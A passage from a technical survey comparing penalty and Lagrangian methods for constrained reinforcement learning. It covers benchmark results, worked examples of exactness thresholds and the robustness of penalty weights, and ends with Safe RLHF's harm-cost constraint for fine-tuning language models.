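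| Task | No penalty | Weight 0.00001 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 100 | RCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4%, 94 | 37.4%, 65 | 32.8%, 17 | 2.4%, 12 | 24.0%, 73 |
| Walker2d | 24.6%, 3364 | 28.4%, 3199 | 13.6%, 824 | 17.8%, 266 | 25.2%, 592 |
| Hopper | 31.5%, 2611 | 31.4%, 1768 | 15.7%, 866 | 14.3%, 329 | 26.0%, 1139 |
| Humanoid | 28.6%, 617 | 28.1%, 617 | 28.5%, 1152 | 30.5%, 119 | 24.3%, 606 |
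| HalfCheetah | 37.8%, 2990 | 40.8%, 2462 | 13.9%, 0 | 13.9%, −2 | 26.7%, 1547 |
| Ant | 36.7%, 1313 | 35.9%, 1234 | 16.6%, 1012 | 16.7%, 957 | 15.2%, 1032 |

A weight of 0.1 worked for the Ant but not for the HalfCheetah. The Ant earned almost as much reward as under RCPO, while the HalfCheetah stayed far below the limit but earned nothing. This is probably because both robots learned to stand nearly still. The Ant task gives a bonus for every step the robot stays upright, whereas the HalfCheetah earns reward only by running. The HalfCheetah thus overshot the constrained optimum and ended at an extreme, as the policy in the running example does when w is above 1.

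On Walker2d, the policy trained without a penalty already stayed within the limit and obtained more than five times as much reward as RCPO. If the limit does not bind, λ* is zero and no penalty is needed. Tessler and colleagues therefore exclude this task from their claim that RCPO did better than the fixed weights.

Some of the results suggest that training stopped short of the optimum. Suppose that policies with costs C₁ and C₂ are optimal for weights w₁ < w₂. Each scores at least as well as the other under its own weight, and adding the two inequalities gives

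(w₂ − w₁)(C₁ − C₂) ≥ 0.

A larger penalty weight never raises the cost of the optimal policy. Yet the Humanoid's torque rose from 28.5 to 30.5 percent as the weight increased from 0.1 to 100. Its reward also nearly doubled as the weight increased from zero to 0.1, although no penalty can raise the best attainable reward. The table doesn't report the spread between runs, so chance may explain part of these differences.

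Tessler and colleagues argue that a fixed weight can trap training in a poor local optimum because rewards are small at first and grow as the policy improves. A weight that is right at the end of training may make the penalty outweigh the reward at the beginning, so the agent learns only to satisfy the constraint.

The two smallest weights in this experiment differ by a factor of 10,000, and the two largest by a factor of 1,000. The comparison shows that one weight does not transfer between tasks, but with gaps this wide, a weight tuned for each task might still have matched RCPO. Tessler and colleagues cite *Constrained Policy Optimization* by Achiam and colleagues (2017) for the same difficulty in choosing a constant weight.

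### Finer sweeps and an estimate of λ*

The Safety Gym report by Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) gave the field a standard set of tasks and found that simple Lagrangian methods, which adjust the multiplier during training, were competitive. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) write that the report did not analyze the role of the multiplier. They analyze it in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, using eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. In four tasks a robot navigates around hazards, and in the other four it must keep to a speed limit.

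The experiments used 25 fixed linear penalty weights, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 10. Each combination of weight and task had ten independent runs with different random seeds, for a total of 2,000 training runs of 35 million steps each. The resulting plots show reward against cost, averaged over the last 5 percent of training.

The resulting curve is an empirical version of the perturbation function, and its slope at a given cost limit estimates λ*. The slopes differed between tasks and between cost limits within one task, so a weight tuned for a limit of 25 may be wrong for a limit of 10, even if nothing else changes.

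The linear penalty limits which points the curve can show. Where the true perturbation function is straight, an exactly optimized linear penalty identifies only the ends of the straight piece, and where the function dips, the penalty misses the points in the dip. Spoor and colleagues smoothed the curve through their points, which can hide such gaps. They also treat the penalized problem at λ* as equivalent to the constrained one, but the monitoring problem is a counterexample.

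In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained a Lagrangian method under cost limits of 15, 25 and 35. Tightening the limit from 25 to 15 lowered reward much more than loosening it to 35 raised reward, which supports the expectation that the perturbation function is concave.

CRAX is a GPU-based set of eight simulated tasks, each with three difficulty levels. Tomilin and colleagues used it to compare a fixed linear penalty, called PPOCost, with methods that take the cost limit into account. They trained each policy for 500 million steps with ten seeds and called it safe if its average cost was below 25. The table shows how many of the eight tasks had safe results at each level.

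| Method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Tasks with the best safe reward, out of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no penalty | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| PPOCost, fixed linear penalty | 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, adjusted multiplier | 7 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| P3O, hinge penalty | 5 | 6 | 6 | 8 |

The linear penalty did well on the easiest level, but two of its seven safe results were on tasks where PPO without a penalty was also safe. On the harder levels, policies trained with the linear penalty usually exceeded the limit.

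Studies of other training setups found similar sensitivity. In offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns only from recorded data, *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) held the weight constant on a simulated drone task under several cost limits. Policies tended to ignore the limit when the weight was too small and to sacrifice reward when it was too large. *OSIL* (2026), which learns by imitating recorded behavior, tried five coefficients from 0.0001 to 0.1 on a navigation task. An adaptive coefficient consistently led to lower cost than a fixed one, although lower cost alone does not show that the policy was better. Both papers propose adaptive methods, and each ran this comparison on a single task.

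*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested eight fixed penalty weights from 0.3 to 1,000 on trained agents that adapt to a new task without changing their parameters. It chose the weight with the fewest violations among those that did not clearly reduce the reward. No weight qualified on the CarGoal task, so it used the smallest, 0.3. Even a range spanning more than three orders of magnitude can therefore start too high for a particular task.

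### An argument for constraints over penalties

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* that a fixed linear penalty is usually the wrong default for a non-negotiable requirement. Their main mathematical example minimizes cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε, which has the solution x = arcsin ε. With a linear penalty c · sin x instead of the constraint, the optimum is x = π/2 for c < 1 and x = 0 for c > 1. At c = 1 the two endpoints tie, and the constrained solution has a higher penalized objective than either.

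This is a worse failure than in the running example, where p = 0.3 at least ties for the best score at w = 1. It happens because the curve of attainable objective and constraint values bends the wrong way, which also causes the duality gap in the two-choice network with reward θ².

Ramirez and colleagues do not extend their critique to penalties on violations, and a hinge penalty does solve this example. For ε = 0.3, the objective at the solution is 0.954, and moving to x = π/2 lowers it to zero but exceeds the limit by 0.7. The hinge is therefore exact for κ above 0.954/0.7, or about 1.36. Gradient training may still fail, because at κ = 2 it moves toward the limit from starting points below x = 1.11 but toward π/2 from points above it.

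Their second example, on tuning, required a classifier to assign one of two classes an average probability of at least 70 percent. Of 20 penalty coefficients spread over six orders of magnitude, the 14 smallest left the average between about 50 and 54 percent, and the six largest raised it to 75 percent or more. A Lagrangian method reached the target with 15 of 20 step sizes from the same grid and achieved 84 percent accuracy, compared with 74 percent for the penalty coefficient that came closest to the target.

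The authors acknowledge that a finer search between 1 and 2.15 might find a suitable coefficient. The example therefore shows that tuning takes effort, but it doesn't show that no suitable coefficient exists. In another example, finding a coefficient that gave a network the required sparsity took seven complete training runs. A Lagrangian run took less than 2 percent longer than a single penalized run.

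Ramirez and colleagues also object that a linear penalty reduces accountability. Raising a limit visibly relaxes the requirement, but lowering a coefficient has the same effect and can look like routine tuning. This objection does not apply to a hinge penalty, which contains the limit d explicitly, so anyone can compare the measured cost with it.

The paper considers several counterarguments. A penalty may be the better model when the constraint is only a preference, and it may be an adequate baseline in practice. Constrained methods can oscillate, their constraint estimates come from small batches, and a constraint that holds on the training data may fail on new data. The paper's reply is that a fixed penalty leaves the problem just as noisy and nonconvex and adds the difficulty of choosing a coefficient. None of the paper's own experiments trains a policy, and for policies the comparison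 is less simple. Replacing a linear penalty with a hinge removes one problem but introduces another, because noise biases the hinge but not the linear penalty.

### Hinge penalties with one weight for several tasks

Zhang and colleagues tested P3O, whose exactness theorem has the gaps described earlier, on two tasks, each with a single cost limit. In AntCircle, a four-legged robot earns reward for running around a large circle, but each step outside a narrow strip adds a cost of 1. In PointGather, a simple agent collects apples and avoids bombs, and each bomb it hits adds a cost of 1. They compared P3O with PPO-Lagrangian and with two methods that restrict each policy update, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) and FOCOPS. The table gives averages over five seeds with 95 percent confidence intervals.

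| Method | AntCircle reward | AntCircle cost (limit 50) | PointGather reward | PointGather cost (limit 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | 253.92 ± 11.67 | 46.18 ± 7.49 | 4.57 ± 0.54 | 0.51 ± 0.10 |
| CPO | 214.45 ± 26.32 | 57.66 ± 9.42 | 3.11 ± 0.29 | 0.73 ± 0.17 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 189.82 ± 52.12 | 27.71 ± 7.33 | 3.49 ± 0.33 | 0.48 ± 0.09 |
| FOCOPS | 232.08 ± 19.87 | 34.50 ± 11.21 | 3.14 ± 0.79 | 0.51 ± 0.14 |

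P3O had the highest average reward on both tasks, with costs close to the limits. On AntCircle, part of its advantage may come from using more of the permitted cost than PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS did.

These costs are compatible with an exact penalty but do not establish one. The interval for AntCircle runs from 38.7 to 53.7, so the true average could be on either side of the limit. The paper's intervals use the normal distribution. With only five seeds, the t distribution is more appropriate and would make them about 40 percent wider.

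Sampling noise could also explain a cost slightly below 50. Each update used about 30 episodes. With that many, the normal approximation for an independent gate gives a shortfall of 3.8 if κ is 20 times λ* and the cost of one episode has a standard deviation of about 13. The paper reports neither λ* nor that standard deviation, so we can't tell from this result whether the shortfall came from noise bias, incomplete training or chance.

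PointGather's reward already includes a penalty of 1 for each bomb, so the agent in effect faces a linear penalty as well as the hinge. If the limit binds, the multiplier that κ must exceed is 1 lower than it would be without this built-in penalty. PPO without the hinge still exceeded the limit, so the built-in penalty was not enough by itself.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the cost limit on AntCircle, which is a more informative test, and report that P3O converged to each new limit. One fixed linear weight could not have produced this result, because its training problem does not depend on the limit. With the hinge penalty, one fixed κ is enough if it exceeds the threshold for every limit tested.

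They also varied κ and found learning stable over a wide range, but they report only learning curves, with no table of final costs. Exactness would produce such a plateau, and the state-wise hinge for autonomous driving had one too. To locate the threshold, a sweep has to include weights small enough for the penalty to fail, and an independent estimate of λ* has to agree with the point of failure. Neither set of hinge experiments included such an estimate.

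The same weight, κ = 20, worked on tasks with limits as different as 50 and 0.5. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to rescaling the estimated advantages. They also describe a version that increases κ within each update, and say that it and the fixed-κ version both work well. But they report no runs with a fixed κ and unscaled advantages, so the experiments do not show how much the rescaling contributes.

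The rescaling may also move the kink during an update. If the algorithm divides the cost advantages by their standard deviation σ_C but does not rescale the measured excess, the two terms of the hinge are in different units. With σ_C = 5, the policy would have to reduce its estimated cost by five times the actual excess before the penalty reached zero. The paper does not report whether the algorithm rescales the excess.

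In a navigation task with limits of 25 for entering hazards and 20 for hitting pillars, P3O satisfied both limits with a single κ when its objective contained a hinge term for each. When the objective contained only one of these terms, the policy broke the other limit.

The CRAX experiments provide an independent check, although Tomilin and colleagues say their P3O raises the penalty weight when the policy violates the limit. P3O had the best safe reward on eight of the 24 combinations of task and level, more than any other method, but it exceeded the limit on seven. A hinge penalty can therefore perform well without reliably enforcing the constraint.

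During training on the easiest level, P3O also had a larger cumulative violation than FOCOPS and two Lagrangian methods on seven of the eight tasks. On one of those seven, its cost exceeded the limit by an average of more than 100 percent over the run. P3O learned faster than both Lagrangian methods on five tasks. The larger violations and the faster learning are both consistent with a penalty that has no effect until the policy crosses the limit.

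### A quadratic penalty for exploration

*Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* tested PGP, its quadratic penalty method for exploration, on tasks with a safety limit. The first task was a small grid world that fits the theory's assumptions. The researchers compared PGP with a primal-dual method whose settings they had tuned. They trained with ten random seeds and checked every policy from the last 1,000 epochs, or rounds of training.

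PGP's policies were within 0.1 of meeting the constraint in 97.21 percent of these checks, against 65.33 percent for the comparison method. With a tolerance of 0.01, the figures were 92.43 and 51.01 percent. The 10,000 checks for each method come from only ten runs, so they measure stability late in training much better than variation between runs.

The tolerance matters because a quadratic penalty leaves a violation of roughly λ*/(2β), so staying within 0.1 requires a β of about 5λ*, and staying within 0.01 about 50λ*. Violations decreased steadily when the researchers raised β, as this formula predicts. Entropy hardly changed once the policy met the constraint.

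The main cost of a large weight was slower training:

| Weight β | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epochs until convergence | 2,200 | 2,800 | 3,500 | 5,000 | 7,000 | 10,000 |

The penalty weight increased by a factor of 20,000, but training time increased by a factor of only 4.5. Training time therefore grew much more slowly than the method's convergence bound, which grows in proportion to β when β is large. The smallest weights gave the fastest runs but also the largest violations, so the fastest runs are not necessarily the most useful.

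The second task was to swing a pole upright on a cart without moving the cart too far from the center. Over the last 500 epochs of five seeds, PGP was within 0.01 of meeting the constraint in 94.49 percent of checks, compared with 53.33 percent for the rival method. PGP kept the pole up for more than 60 steps in 86.11 percent of checks, compared with 41.64 percent for the rival method.

Final entropy was again similar for weights from 10 to 200. But with β = 200, the final policies were on average 13.7 units below the limit, where a quadratic penalty is zero. The weight has no direct effect at such policies, so this similarity is little evidence of how the penalty behaves at a binding limit.

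These experiments also maximize entropy rather than task reward, so PGP's robustness to β may not hold for ordinary rewards, which have ties and nearly deterministic optimal policies.

### Seeds, tuning and the spread of costs

Five seeds are few for such comparisons. Tomilin and colleagues trained every method in CRAX with 20 seeds on the easiest level and calculated how precise the results would have been with fewer. On average, the 95 percent confidence interval was plus or minus 90 percent of the mean with two seeds, 40 percent with three and 22 percent with five. P3O's intervals for cost in its original experiments are similar, at 16 and 20 percent of the mean.

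A narrow interval can also mislead. On two CRAX tasks, three seeds happened to give similar results, so their interval was narrower than the one from all 20. Even with 20 seeds, the interval on the hardest tasks was about 30 percent of the mean, because some runs never learned a useful policy.

Settings unrelated to the constraint can matter more than the choice of penalty. PPO's clipping range, for example, limits how far the policy changes in one update. Tomilin and colleagues lowered it from 0.3 to 0.1 on a task where the agent pushes a block to a goal. This change alone raised the rewards of P3O and two Lagrangian methods from between 25 and 34 to about 81, above that of FOCOPS. By comparison, P3O's lead over FOCOPS on AntCircle was only 9 percent.

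Average costs also do not show how violations are spread over episodes. In PointGather, an average of 0.5 could mean the agent hits one bomb in half of the episodes, or all eight bombs in one episode out of sixteen. The intervals in the P3O results describe differences between seeds, so they cannot distinguish these cases. The spread over episodes would also indicate how strongly sampling noise shifts the hinge's optimum.

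All these policies were trained and tested in simulators, where violations are harmless and episodes are easy to generate. A single CRAX run used 500 million steps. A physical robot would have far fewer episodes to estimate its cost from, so the hinge's bias would be larger, and every violation during training would have real consequences.

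## Weights adjusted during training, and what a change of conditions does to them

A fixed hinge weight has to exceed λ*, which the designer does not know before training. Many algorithms therefore adjust the weight on cost during training, raising it while the policy exceeds the cost limit.

### Multiplier ascent

The simplest rule changes the multiplier after each policy update in proportion to the excess cost:

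λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)),

where η is a step size. The policy then follows ∇J_R − λ∇J_C. PPO-Lagrangian and RCPO both work this way.

*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) identifies this rule as integral control. Apart from the floor at zero, λ is η times the sum of all past excess costs, so it reacts late. It keeps rising until the cost is back at the limit, and by then it is too high.

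Suppose training in the running example changes p directly with a step size of 0.01, uses η = 0.25, and starts from p = 0.3 and λ = 0. Then p swings between about 0.1 and 0.5 in cycles of roughly 126 updates, while λ swings between 0 and 2. The averages over a cycle are correct, at p = 0.3 and λ = 1. But the policy breaks the limit half the time, and the final policy depends on when training stops. A smaller η makes the cycles longer and the swings in p wider.

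Stooke and colleagues build on a 1988 analysis by Platt and Barr, in which the parameters move like a weight on a spring. The damping comes from the curvature of the reward and cost functions, and training converges if the Lagrangian is strictly concave in the parameters. In the running example, both functions are straight lines, so there is no damping.

Convergence proofs for policies usually assume that λ changes more slowly than the policy. Stooke and colleagues note that training can then produce many policies that violate the constraint before the penalty takes full effect. Even if λ starts at λ*, it can drift away because each update only partly optimizes the policy.

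### Proportional and derivative terms

Their remedy is proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, which adds two faster terms:

λ = max(0, K_P(J_C − d) + K_I·I + K_D·D).

The term I is the running sum of excess costs, with a floor of zero. D is the latest increase in cost, or zero if the cost fell. The constants K_P, K_I and K_D set the strength of each term.

The proportional term supplies the missing damping. In the running example, with K_I = 0.25, a K_P of about 10 removes the oscillation, because an excess of 0.1 then raises the multiplier by 1 immediately. The derivative term responds to a rising cost before the policy reaches the limit. In this example, it would only slow the oscillation by itself, and Stooke and colleagues warn that it can cause instability. On a simulated button-pressing task, the cost and multiplier oscillated throughout training under the ordinary rule, but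 PID control damped the oscillation.

PID control has three constants to tune, and Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* that it still lags and is sensitive to its settings. They use active disturbance rejection control, which estimates disturbances and compensates for them, and they treat multiplier ascent and PID control as special cases of it. In the best cases, they report 74 percent fewer violations, 89 percent smaller violations and 67 percent lower average costs. A lower average cost is not in itself an improvement if the policy was already within the limit.

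### Augmented Lagrangians and weights that never come down

An augmented Lagrangian combines a multiplier with a quadratic penalty. Dai, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Augmented Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use one in their algorithm APPO. With one limit and a penalty weight β, the policy maximizes

J_R − (β/2) · [ max(0, λ/β + J_C − d)² − λ²/β² ],

and the multiplier then becomes max(0, λ + β(J_C − d)). The price of cost in the policy gradient is also max(0, λ + β(J_C − d)), so the method closely resembles PID control with K_P = K_I = β and no derivative term.

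Near the optimum, the remaining violation is about (λ* − λ)/β, so it disappears at a finite β once λ reaches λ*. A quadratic penalty alone would need an infinite weight to remove it. In the running example with λ = 0.8 and β = 5, the best policy is p = 0.34, a violation of 0.04. The update then raises λ to 0.8 + 5 × 0.04 = 1, and the next optimum is p = 0.3. In practice, convergence takes longer because each update improves the policy only a little.

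APPO multiplies β by a fixed factor whenever the measured violation exceeds 1/β. The published algorithm never lowers β. The tolerance 1/β shrinks as β grows, so sampling noise alone can eventually trigger further increases. In the running example, the average cost of a batch of 100 episodes has a standard deviation of 0.046 when the policy is at the cost limit. When β reaches about 22, noise exceeds the tolerance in one batch out of six, and this share rises toward one half as β grows. A larger β also requires smaller policy steps.

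The algorithm in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) raises its penalty weight by a factor of 1 + ν at every update, whether or not the policy is safe, and keeps the weight at 1 or more. With ν = 0.001, for example, the weight would double about every 690 updates.

A rising penalty weight eventually passes any finite threshold. With exact costs, raising it further would not change the optimum, but with sampled costs, a large weight on a hinge penalty leaves part of the cost limit unused. If violations early in training push the weight up, the final policy may be too cautious.

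### Penalties that begin inside the limit

A penalty can also avoid lag by calculating the price from the current cost instead of accumulating it. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, call their version Incrementally Penalized PPO. Its weight κ stays fixed, but the slope of the penalty grows as the cost approaches the limit:

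price = κ · e^((J_C − d)/α) below the limit, and κ above it.

Their theorem states that the method solves the constrained problem if κ is at least the largest multiplier. But training settles where the weight on the cost equals λ*. The cost there is d − α ln(κ/λ*), which is below the limit d whenever κ exceeds λ*. In the running example, κ = 2 and α = 0.1 give p = 0.23. At κ = λ*, the policy p = 0.3 is optimal, but so is every larger p. The method's penalty is therefore smoother than the hinge but not exact.

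In experiments with a cost limit of 25, Hazra and colleagues found that two simulated robots stayed within the limit at α = 0.5, but at α = 0.1 they earned more reward and often exceeded it. Sampling noise or a weight below λ* could explain these violations, but smoothing alone cannot, because it moves the optimum inward for any κ above λ*.

*Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a logarithmic barrier with a constant τ. The barrier's slope with respect to J_C is 1/(τ(d − J_C)) inside the limit, but it is capped at τ close to the limit and beyond it. If λ* is below τ, training settles with J_C below the limit by 1/(τλ*). With τ = 20, the running example ends at p = 0.25. If λ* exceeds τ, the barrier fails in the same way as a hinge penalty with too small a weight.

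Experiments on four running tasks, with six seeds each, compared the barrier method with a Lagrangian version of TRPO, a predecessor of PPO. Average costs under the barrier were 4 to 6 percent below the limit, as expected for a penalty that starts before the limit is reached, and they varied less than under the Lagrangian method. On HalfCheetah, with a limit of 450, the barrier method's cost was 432 ± 16 and the Lagrangian method's was 515 ± 294. The barrier method also earned more reward on all four tasks, but it includes an extra reward for exploring near the limit, so the barrier may not account for the whole difference.

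### How the adjusted weights perform

Spoor and colleagues trained policies with multiplier ascent, PID control and the best fixed multiplier from their sweep. In an earlier version of the study, *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), multiplier ascent matched the best fixed multiplier on two navigation tasks and beat it on two others. They attributed the advantage to multiplier ascent taking a different path through training. The revised study covers eight tasks, each at two cost limits, and no method was consistently best.

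On the four speed-limited tasks with a limit of 25, the average costs over ten seeds were:

| Task | Fixed multiplier | Multiplier ascent | PID control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 6.3 | 24.5 | 26.6 |
| Walker2d | 3.0 | 22.6 | 29.8 |
| HalfCheetah | 4.8 | 22.3 | 16.8 |
| Ant | 0.5 | 27.8 | 18.6 |

Multiplier ascent came within 3 units of the limit on every task, while the fixed multiplier left most of the permitted cost unused. Spoor and colleagues attribute such misses to smoothing in their estimate of λ*. A linear penalty could miss the limit in this way even with an accurate multiplier, because it tends to select an extreme policy.

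The study is a weak test of PID control. It used only one setting, with K_P and K_I both 0.0001 and no derivative term. At that setting, an excess of 100 cost units adds only 0.01 to the multiplier through the proportional term, so the term provides very little damping. In the earlier version, the multiplier was steadier under this rule, but the cost was still unstable near the limit.

Belouadah and colleagues designed CSPO to shorten the lag. While the policy breaks the limit, CSPO adds a temporary correction to the multiplier:

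effective λ = λ + α(J_C − d)/(|∇J_C|² + ε),

where α controls the strength and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The correction is largest where the cost is flat, which is where an ordinary penalty gradient is weakest. For the one-parameter network with α = 0.3, it would be about 0.3 at p = 0.35 and 86 at p = 0.95, although CSPO clips and smooths the scaling factor in practice. The correction is zero within the limit, so it does not change the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker points of the constrained problem.

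They tested nine tasks with five seeds and a cost limit of 25. Each cell gives reward, then cost, for five of those tasks.

| Task | Multiplier ascent | PID control | APPO | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3134, 24.3 | 3190, 25.3 | 2961, 24.5 | 3232, 24.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 1841, 24.6 | 2798, 24.2 | 1771, 23.1 | 2008, 15.5 |
| Hopper | 607, 22.6 | 1579, 21.4 | 1230, 23.6 | 1692, 7.1 |
| CarGoal | 27.7, 26.8 | 6.2, 24.6 | 26.0, 25.0 | 27.1, 24.0 |
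| PointGoal | 21.8, 22.0 | 6.4, 25.1 | 23.1, 24.3 | 23.8, 23.7 |

CSPO stayed within the limit on all nine tasks and usually had the best reward among methods that did so, but PID control had a much higher reward on HalfCheetah. PID control did poorly on the navigation tasks, CarGoal and PointGoal. Dai and colleagues also found it weak on PointGoal, where its reward was 11.3 and APPO's was 23.6. Both groups were comparing their own algorithms against PID control, so some of the gap may come from tuning.

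CSPO also needs tuning. Belouadah and colleagues used α = 0.85 for the running tasks and 0.3 for navigation. They warn that noisy cost gradients make the scaling less effective. CSPO makes smaller corrections where the cost is steep to avoid overshooting, so recovery from a violation took an average of 5 to 7 epochs there, compared with 2 to 4 where the cost was flat.

### When rewards or costs change

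The exactness threshold is the reward gained per unit of cost, so it can change when either the reward or the cost changes. A frozen policy keeps its action probabilities, and the penalty no longer affects it. If training continues with the old penalty weight, however, the policy may move to a new optimum that exceeds the cost limit.

The table shows both cases for the running example, starting from p = 0.3 with a hinge weight of 1.5 and keeping the limit at 0.3.

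| Change to the risky action | New λ* | Correct p | Cost of the frozen policy | Result of further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | p = 0.3, cost 0.3 |
| Reward rises to 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | p = 1, cost 1 |
| Cost falls to 0.5 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.15 | p = 1, cost 0.5 |
| Cost rises to 2 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.6 | p = 0.15, cost 0.3 |

A higher cost makes the frozen policy unsafe but lowers the threshold, so further training corrects it. A higher reward or a lower cost leaves the frozen policy safe, but further training makes the agent take the risky action every time. Making an action less harmful can therefore cause a violation, because the old penalty no longer outweighs the reward.

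Lower costs can reduce the threshold instead of raising it, because they also make the limit easier to meet. Suppose the agent has a third action with reward 0.8 and cost 0.2, and the limit is 0.15. Raising the limit slightly would then add 4 units of reward per unit of cost allowed, so λ* is 4. If all costs halve, the agent can take the third action every time without exceeding the limit, and λ* falls to 0.5.

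The threshold can also move when only the frequencies of the starting states change. In the earlier example, the risky action earns 3 in one starting state and 1 in the other. If the first state occurs 20 percent of the time, the best policy always takes the risk there and takes it in the second state only as often as the remaining 0.1 of the cost limit allows, so λ* = 1. If the first state becomes as common as the second, λ* rises to 3. A hinge weight of 1.5 then leads the agent to take every risk in the first state, at an average cost of 0.5, which exceeds the limit of 0.3.

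Multiplier ascent can follow such changes, but only by accumulating violations. When the risky reward in the running example rises to 2.5, λ must rise by 1.5, so the excess costs must add up to 1.5/η, however the policy behaves in the meantime. With η = 0.035, the value Spoor and colleagues used, that total is about 43. The excess is at most 0.7 per update, so recovery takes at least 62 updates. A proportional term reacts sooner. A barrier adjusts without a multiplier as long as the new λ* is below τ. With τ = 20, the same change moves the barrier's optimum from p = 0.25 to 0.28.

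Rescaling the cost gradient is another partial defense. Stooke and colleagues multiply it by |∇J_R|/|∇J_C|, which equals λ* throughout the running example. If a hinge used this factor, a weight of 1.5 would become 3.75 after the reward rises to 2.5, and 3 after the cost halves, both above the new thresholds. With real policies, noise inflates both gradient lengths, so the ratio is less reliable. Spoor and colleagues used this rescaling, but the best fixed multiplier still varied between tasks and cost limits.

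Yang, Wang and colleagues also cite a 2023 method by Ding and Lavaei that periodically restarts primal-dual training to handle constraints that change over time. An agent can keep updating its multipliers after training, as in the state-augmented method for the monitoring problem.

There is very little direct evidence on how often a shift leaves a previously adequate weight below the threshold. The failures in the table follow from the theory, and none of the experiments above trained a policy with an adequate hinge weight, changed the rewards or costs, and then continued training with the same weight. A designer can watch for a cost that stays well above the limit while the hinge is active, which suggests that the weight is too small.

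### A limit that must hold under several possible dynamics

A designer who expects conditions to change can require the policy to meet its limit for every set of transition probabilities in some range. This is a robust CMDP, in which the policy's reward and its constraint each take their worst value over the range. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* proves that such a problem can have a duality gap even when all stationary stochastic policies are allowed.

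The paper's example has two states, A and B. In A, the agent can stay or try to move to B, and an attempt succeeds with an unknown probability between 0.25 and 0.75. From B it always returns to A. It earns 1 for each step in A, but its discounted number of steps in B must be at least ρ. The reward is lowest if attempts usually succeed, but the requirement is hardest to meet if they usually fail.

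With γ = 0.5, a policy that guarantees v discounted steps in B has a worst-case reward of

(2 − v)/(1 + v).

This curve lies below the straight line between its endpoints, which produces a duality gap. The paper calculates the gap for ρ = 1, but no policy can guarantee a value of ρ above 2/9. For ρ = 0.1, the best constrained reward is 1.727 and the dual value is 1.755, a gap of 0.027.

In an ordinary CMDP, every average of two policies has a stationary policy that matches it. Here, one stationary policy would have to match the average under both worst cases at once. If the agent could choose at random, at the start of each episode, between always staying and always trying to move, that would close the gap in this example. The paper notes that a 2024 result by Zhang and colleagues also restores strong duality by using a different set of policies.

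A hinge penalty can be exact despite the gap. For ρ = 0.1, a hinge on the worst-case shortfall is exact when its weight exceeds 3/1.1 (about 2.73), which is higher than the dual multiplier of 2.45.

The paper's own algorithm avoids multipliers and penalty weights altogether. It estimates the worst-case reward and constraint values of the current policy and then does one of three things:

- If the policy breaks a constraint by more than a tolerance, the update improves that constraint and ignores the reward.
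- If the policy meets the constraints but its reward has fallen too far below a stored target, the update improves the reward.
- Otherwise, the algorithm saves the policy and sets the target to its reward.

As published, the last case includes no policy update, so an implementation would have to raise the target further for training to continue.

A rule that switches between improving reward and reducing cost has no weight that could fall below the threshold. In the running example, it would keep p near 0.3 even after the risky reward rises to 2.5. However, the robust guarantee is weaker than exactness. After T updates, the reward shortfall and the violation are each bounded by a term that shrinks as 1/√T plus a term proportional to the size of the uncertainty set. The second term does not shrink with more training. An earlier version of the paper omitted it because of an error in the proof,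 which was found during the public review.

The paper tested the method on a small grid where an agent has to reach a target without hitting obstacles or leaving the grid. The agent did not slip during training but slipped at random during testing. The robust method learned a longer route that stays safe when the agent slips, while a similar method that ignored uncertainty chose the shortest route, which can break the limit when the agent slips. The policies were frozen during the test, and the result depends on an uncertainty set that the designer chose in advance. A change outside that set could make the longer route unsafe too.

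## Language models fine-tuned under a harm-cost limit

A language model is a policy whose state is the text so far and whose action is the next token, a word or part of a word. Fine-tuning methods often score only the finished response y to a prompt x, so the problem reduces to a CMDP with one step. A reward model r(x, y) scores how helpful the response is, and a cost model c(x, y) scores how harmful it is. Designers train both networks on human judgments. The language model then has to

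maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π, π_ref) subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ d,

where the averages run over prompts and responses. The KL term is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence of the policy from a reference model π_ref, usually the model before this stage of training. It discourages large departures from the reference, and β sets its strength.

### Safe RLHF and its multiplier

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) brought this constrained problem into reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method for training a language model on human preferences. Their annotators ranked responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and labeled a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. The cost model learns from the rankings and the labels. Its score is meant to be positive for unsafe responses and negative for safe ones, and has no fixed upper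 or lower bound.

The original goal was a cost of at most zero for every response. Because that is hard to train for, Dai and colleagues limited the average instead. Their algorithm keeps a moving average v of the excess cost and updates the multiplier along with the policy:

ln λ ← ln λ + αλv.

Updating the logarithm of λ keeps λ positive, but each update changes λ by only about αλ²v. For the same α and v, a multiplier that has fallen to 0.1 therefore changes 100 times more slowly than a multiplier of 1.

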